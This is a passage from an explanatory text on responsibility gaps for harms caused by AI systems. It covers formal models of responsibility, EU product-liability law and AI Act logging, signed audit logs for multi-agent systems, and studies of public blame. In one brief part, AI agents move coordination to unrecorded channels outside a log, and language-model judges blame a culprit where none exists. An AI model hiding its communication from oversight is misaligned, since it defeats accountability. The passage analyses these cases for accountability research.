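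A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. An explanation tool that works only after the refusal might help the clerk talk to the applicant, but it does not show that anybody could have foreseen the mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a broader test, which they call tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in the system's design or use should understand what it can and cannot do, and should recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for that action. The bank could apply this test before it buys a model. If it could find no such person and bought the model anyway, somebody should answer for the decision to buy it.

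### A gap between two agents

Jiang and Naumov (2025) define part of this problem mathematically in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They count an agent as responsible for a harm if the agent could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If the harm happens and no agent had such an action, there is a responsibility gap.

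Their example is an innocent prisoner on death row. In many US states, a clemency board decides first, and the governor can grant clemency only if the board supports it.

| Board | Governor | Prisoner | Who could have guaranteed his survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes | Has no power to grant | Executed | Nobody |
| Supports | Refuses | Executed | The governor |
| Supports | Grants | Lives | – |

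The first row is a gap. The governor could do nothing, and the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might have refused anyway. Many people would still blame the board, which suggests the definition is too narrow.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to capture that intuition. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have been responsible for any execution, so the board could have prevented the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if n agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what the earlier agents did, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. With two agents, if nobody has first-order responsibility for a harm, somebody has second-order responsibility.

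Ruling out first-order gaps in advance is harder. A designer has to check that for every harmful combination of actions, there is an agent with an action that would have avoided the harm for every later response. This alternation of "for every", "there is" and "for every" makes the problem Π₃-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general as the number of agents grows. Checking order d is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order is harder still. Checking that exactly one agent will be responsible for every harm is easier (Π₂-complete). This difficulty matters little for a bank with three people in the chain, but it could matter for a company running hundreds of software agents.

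A designer can always close the gap by giving the last agent the power to prevent the harm. If the bank's clerk can approve any application regardless of its score, the clerk could have prevented every wrongful refusal and is responsible for all of them. But the model assumes that agents know what their actions will lead to, and a clerk with 48 seconds to decide does not. A bank could therefore close the gap on paper by making the clerk a moral crumple zone.

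### The revised Product Liability Directive

Even when somebody is responsible, the victim may be unable to prove it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, deals with part of this problem. It requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

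A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could not defend itself just by saying that the dog learned to gallop in the customer's home.

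The child's parents would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. But if they present a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume part of their case in some situations:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.
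- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the link or both if proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the parents show that what they allege is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The company might say that nobody could have foreseen the galloping. The parents could reply that the defect was the lack of a speed limit around people, which an ordinary safety test would have revealed.

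The directive does not help the woman the bank refused. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Financial loss or discrimination alone does not trigger liability. She could claim damages under the GDPR if the bank broke that law, but a mistaken refusal is not always a breach.

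A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue over losses like hers where national law already allows claims based on fault. Courts could in some circumstances have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care led to the AI system's output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year. A claimant not covered by the product rules may therefore still have to show who was careless and how that carelessness led to the decision to refuse her.

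### What event logs can establish

Claimants will often need a record of what the system did. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while banks keep them under the rules for financial records. These duties, too, will apply to credit scoring only from December 2027. In a product liability claim, a court may presume a defect if the product lacks logging equipment that the law requires, according to the new directive's recitals.

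Article 12 does not require anyone to sign the log entries, or require the log to contain enough to run the system again. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that ordinary logs are easy to dispute because they often cannot prove who wrote an entry or whether any are missing. In their design, every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and a recorder seals the messages in a sequence that nobody can alter unnoticed. Software then reruns the incident with some messages changed to find out which ones affected the outcome.

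Suppose one of the bank's agents wrongly reports that a payslip is missing, another wrongly reports that the applicant's identity is unverified, and either report is enough for a refusal. Correcting one report would change nothing, so a test that removes causes singly would clear both agents. Du and Chen instead use the grade

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages whose joint correction would have prevented the harm, and W is any set of other messages that the test must hold fixed. Here X contains both reports and W is empty, so each agent gets a grade of ½. The software labels an agent "culpable" only if the agent also broke a duty that somebody had registered for it beforehand. This label describes the agent's conduct. It does not assign moral blame or settle which person should answer for the agent.

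Du and Chen tested the method on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. Its average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, their method assigned no blame, while the language models used as judges named a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Forged log entries caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 trials when the log was unsigned, but did not change the verdict when it was signed.

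Even a signed log cannot show what agents communicated outside it. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, the software failed to assign some of the responsibility, but it did not assign any to innocent agents. They also prove that where agents can make honest mistakes, no test based only on the log can both clear every agent that kept to its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. The log also cannot establish what the agents' duties should have been. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

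The physical incidents in these tests were simulated, although Du and Chen based them on 42 public records of robot accidents. Exact reruns also require settings that always produce the same output, so a bank that uses a model hosted by another company may get only statistical evidence.

### Whom people blame

Even when the law can identify somebody to pay for a harm, the people who suffered it tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal scholar John Danaher argues that as robots cause more of the harm, people will often not find one, because the robot is not a fitting target and its makers may not be guilty of anything. He calls this a retribution gap and thinks it will be much harder to close than gaps in liability.

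Experiments suggest that people do find someone or something to blame, whether or not the target is appropriate. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In one scenario, an AI system turned down a job applicant called Taylor. In others, it classed Taylor as a non-urgent hospital patient, and in some versions Taylor then died. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

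They blamed developers and users heavily throughout. Whether the system explained its decision made no difference overall, despite hopes that explanations would direct responsibility to the right people. A discriminatory explanation, such as that Taylor was a woman, increased blame mainly for the developer, and a death increased it mainly for the hospital.

Blame for the machine followed a different pattern, depending mostly on whether participants thought that blaming a machine made sense. This result is partly circular, because the researchers took those views from participants' explanations of their own ratings. People who pointed to the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, which is some evidence against the fear that talking about machine decisions shields companies from blame.

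The participants were Americans recruited online who read short scenarios and answered questions about blame, not punishment, so the results do not directly test Danaher's prediction. But participants assigned a good deal of blame without learning whether the developer had tested the system or the hospital had ignored a warning. The public may be more likely to blame somebody before an investigation has established what that person knew and controlled than to find nobody to blame.

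### Compensation without blame

Under strict liability, a victim can be compensated even when nobody is culpable, because the party that pays need not have done wrong. The robot dog's manufacturer may have to compensate the child's family even if every engineer there was careful. This helps the family, which has medical bills whether or not anyone was at fault.

Payment is a poor substitute for the other forms of responsibility, though. Suppose the manufacturer expects the dog to injure two children a year, at €50,000 each, and earns an extra €1 million a year from the dog's longer battery life. It could pay every claim and leave the dog as it is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that liability may not change the behaviour of companies that can easily afford it, and that it does not cover risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm. A regulator could order the company to limit the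 dog's speed, and a manager who knew about the injuries and kept the dog on sale would deserve to be blamed as well as made to pay.

The family may also want to hear from the people who made that decision. On Kiener's view, the family is entitled to an answer even if nobody was at fault, but a quick settlement could end the case before anyone at the company has to explain why the dog could gallop indoors.
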